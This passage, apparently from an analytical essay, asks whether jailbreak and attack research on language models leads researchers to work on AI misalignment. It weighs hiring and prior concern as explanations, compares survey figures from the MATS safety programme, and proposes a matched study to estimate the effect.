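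These conditions favour an established attack researcher over a student with good intentions. They also suggest how attack research could lead to an alignment job without changing anyone's views. Someone who writes a jailbreak paper with a well-known safety researcher gets a reference that employers value, and may then be hired to work on whatever the team needs.

Some of those jobs are on misalignment. OpenAI advertises for a *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations* to reduce the chance of "severe unintended outcomes" from AI agents through training, measurement and oversight. But employers and funders also pay people to keep working on attacks. Schmidt Sciences lists *Maksym Andriushchenko* under its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, and also funds Kolter to find out why an attack on one model works on others. The four doctoral students in the count who joined OpenAI or Anthropic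 have so far published on security or capabilities. Hiring may well explain why many attack researchers changed employer, but there is little public evidence that it made them switch to misalignment.

### Concern that came first

Prior concern is the best-supported explanation for people known for both attacks and alignment. Ethan Perez, Andy Zou and Javier Rando all had some connection to AI safety before their first attacks on language models. The PAIR jailbreak also fits this explanation, since it came from researchers who had no known earlier concern and later did no public work on misalignment.

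Andriushchenko may belong with Perez, Zou and Rando. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, an Open Phil AI fellowship helped support Andriushchenko's doctorate. Perez won the same fellowship, which favoured applicants interested in AI's long-term impacts. Holding it doesn't prove deep concern, since a student may describe robustness research in whatever terms a funder likes. But it does mean that Andriushchenko had safety funding early in what looks like a clear progression from robustness to AI safety.

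Krueger told parliament that extinction was a taboo subject for most of Krueger's time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Some researchers for whom the count found no earlier concern may therefore have been privately worried all along, and some apparent converts may only have started saying so in public.

Published work can also make someone look more worried than they were. The count of possible shifts excludes Carlini because he co-wrote the 2021 agenda. Yet in March 2025 he wrote that he had not been worried five years earlier and had never spoken publicly about his present concerns. He may have become worried between 2020 and 2021, or the agenda's alignment section may have mattered more to his co-authors than to him. The second possibility strengthens the case for counting him as a broad shift, but he attributes his change of mind to better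 models.

### Comparison with a safety training programme

MATS, which aims to turn people into AI safety researchers, reported in a notice for its summer 2026 programme that it had trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. MATS does not explain in the notice how it arrived at the 80% figure, so its results may not be a good standard for judging attack research.

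In an earlier survey, from 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes what they were doing, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning in alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, 78% in total. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. MATS later reported that two more alumni in capabilities jobs had replied too late for the statistics, at least one of them on a team at Anthropic that trains new models.

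People who work in the field are probably more willing to answer such a survey than people who left it. By the same arithmetic used for the five attack papers, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% (0.78 × 0.46), if none of the alumni who didn't answer worked in alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did.

Another dataset avoids the problem of unanswered surveys by looking people up. It covers over 600 alumni of nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. Its compiler estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier developers outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. The estimate was quick and relied on AI tools and personal judgement, with no formal definition of safety work. Several of the fellowships also train people for policy or journalism, who are less likely to be offered a job building models. That makes the alumni hard to compare with people who all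 had the technical skills to write an attack paper.

The two groups would not be comparable even with perfect data, because people who apply to MATS already want to work on AI safety. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS then selects among its applicants. An 80% success rate mostly measures how many people stay in a field they had already chosen, but the bridge argument is about people who hadn't yet made that choice. Attack research could therefore be more persuasive than MATS and still have a far lower success rate.

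The definitions also differ. MATS counts security work as a success, so an attack researcher who never changed subject would count as one. Of the 18 authors checked across the five papers, 12 worked mainly on attacks, security or safeguards, and two more worked on a mix that included misalignment. Together they make up 14 of 18, or 78%, the same figure as in the MATS survey, but none of the 18 clearly made a strict shift. The match is a coincidence, since the share among all 28 authors could be anywhere from 50% to 86%, depending on the ten who were not checked.

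The groups also overlap. Andriushchenko mentors MATS fellows, and Aengus Lynch worked on Best-of-N jailbreaking while training there. A researcher who wrote a jailbreak paper at MATS and later studied deceptive models would fit both routes, and their CV wouldn't show which one led to the later work.

### Following similar researchers who did not work on attacks

MATS could estimate its own effect by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Attack research has no admissions process, so the comparison group has to come from the rest of machine learning.

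A study could start with researchers who were active before 2023 and had no published work on misalignment or stated concern about it. It would pair each one who then worked largely on attacks with someone at the same career stage, with a similar publication record and from a similar university, who worked on something else. Reviewers would classify everyone's papers up to 2026 without knowing which group the author belonged to. If p_A is the share of attack researchers who moved to misalignment and p_C is the share of the others who did, the estimated effect of attack research is

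p_A − p_C.

Suppose 15% of attack researchers moved and 12% of the others did. Only the three-percentage-point difference could be due to attack research, so the 15% alone would overstate the support for the bridge argument. Stronger models, a hiring boom or anything else that affected both groups would account for the other 12 points.

Such a study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level. The count of 28 authors has 13 clear cases and no comparison group.

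The choice of comparison group also matters. Researchers who stayed with attacks on image classifiers are the most similar to jailbreak researchers, but they may have learned the same lesson about worst cases, which would hide an effect of attack research. Researchers who worked on speeding up models did not learn that lesson from their work, but they may differ from jailbreak researchers in other ways. Using both groups would help show whether any effect came from studying attacks in general or attacks on language models in particular.

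The harder problem is that researchers choose their subjects. People who took up jailbreaks in 2023 may already have been more curious about AI safety than those who did not, even if they had never written about it. Studying doctoral students would partly solve this, because their advisers often choose for them. Some students joined a laboratory before 2023 to work on images, and their adviser then switched the whole group to language model attacks. They could be compared with students in the same department whose advisers did not change subject. Neither group could have foreseen the switch when they applied, so a later difference between them would be much better evidence that the work itself had an effect.

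Even this comparison would not show how attack research had its effect. A jailbreak paper might get a student hired at Anthropic, where a manager later assigns a project on deceptive models. Attack research would have caused the move, as the comparison would show, but without changing the student's mind. Dates would help, since a student who wrote about misalignment before changing jobs cannot have been following a new employer's priorities. Before mentioning attack research, interviewers could also ask what had changed the person's mind.

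Private worries are the hardest to recover. Fellowship programmes and funders may still have applications from before 2023 in which people explained why they wanted to study robustness. If the applicants agreed to share them, these applications might show concerns they had been unwilling to put in a paper.
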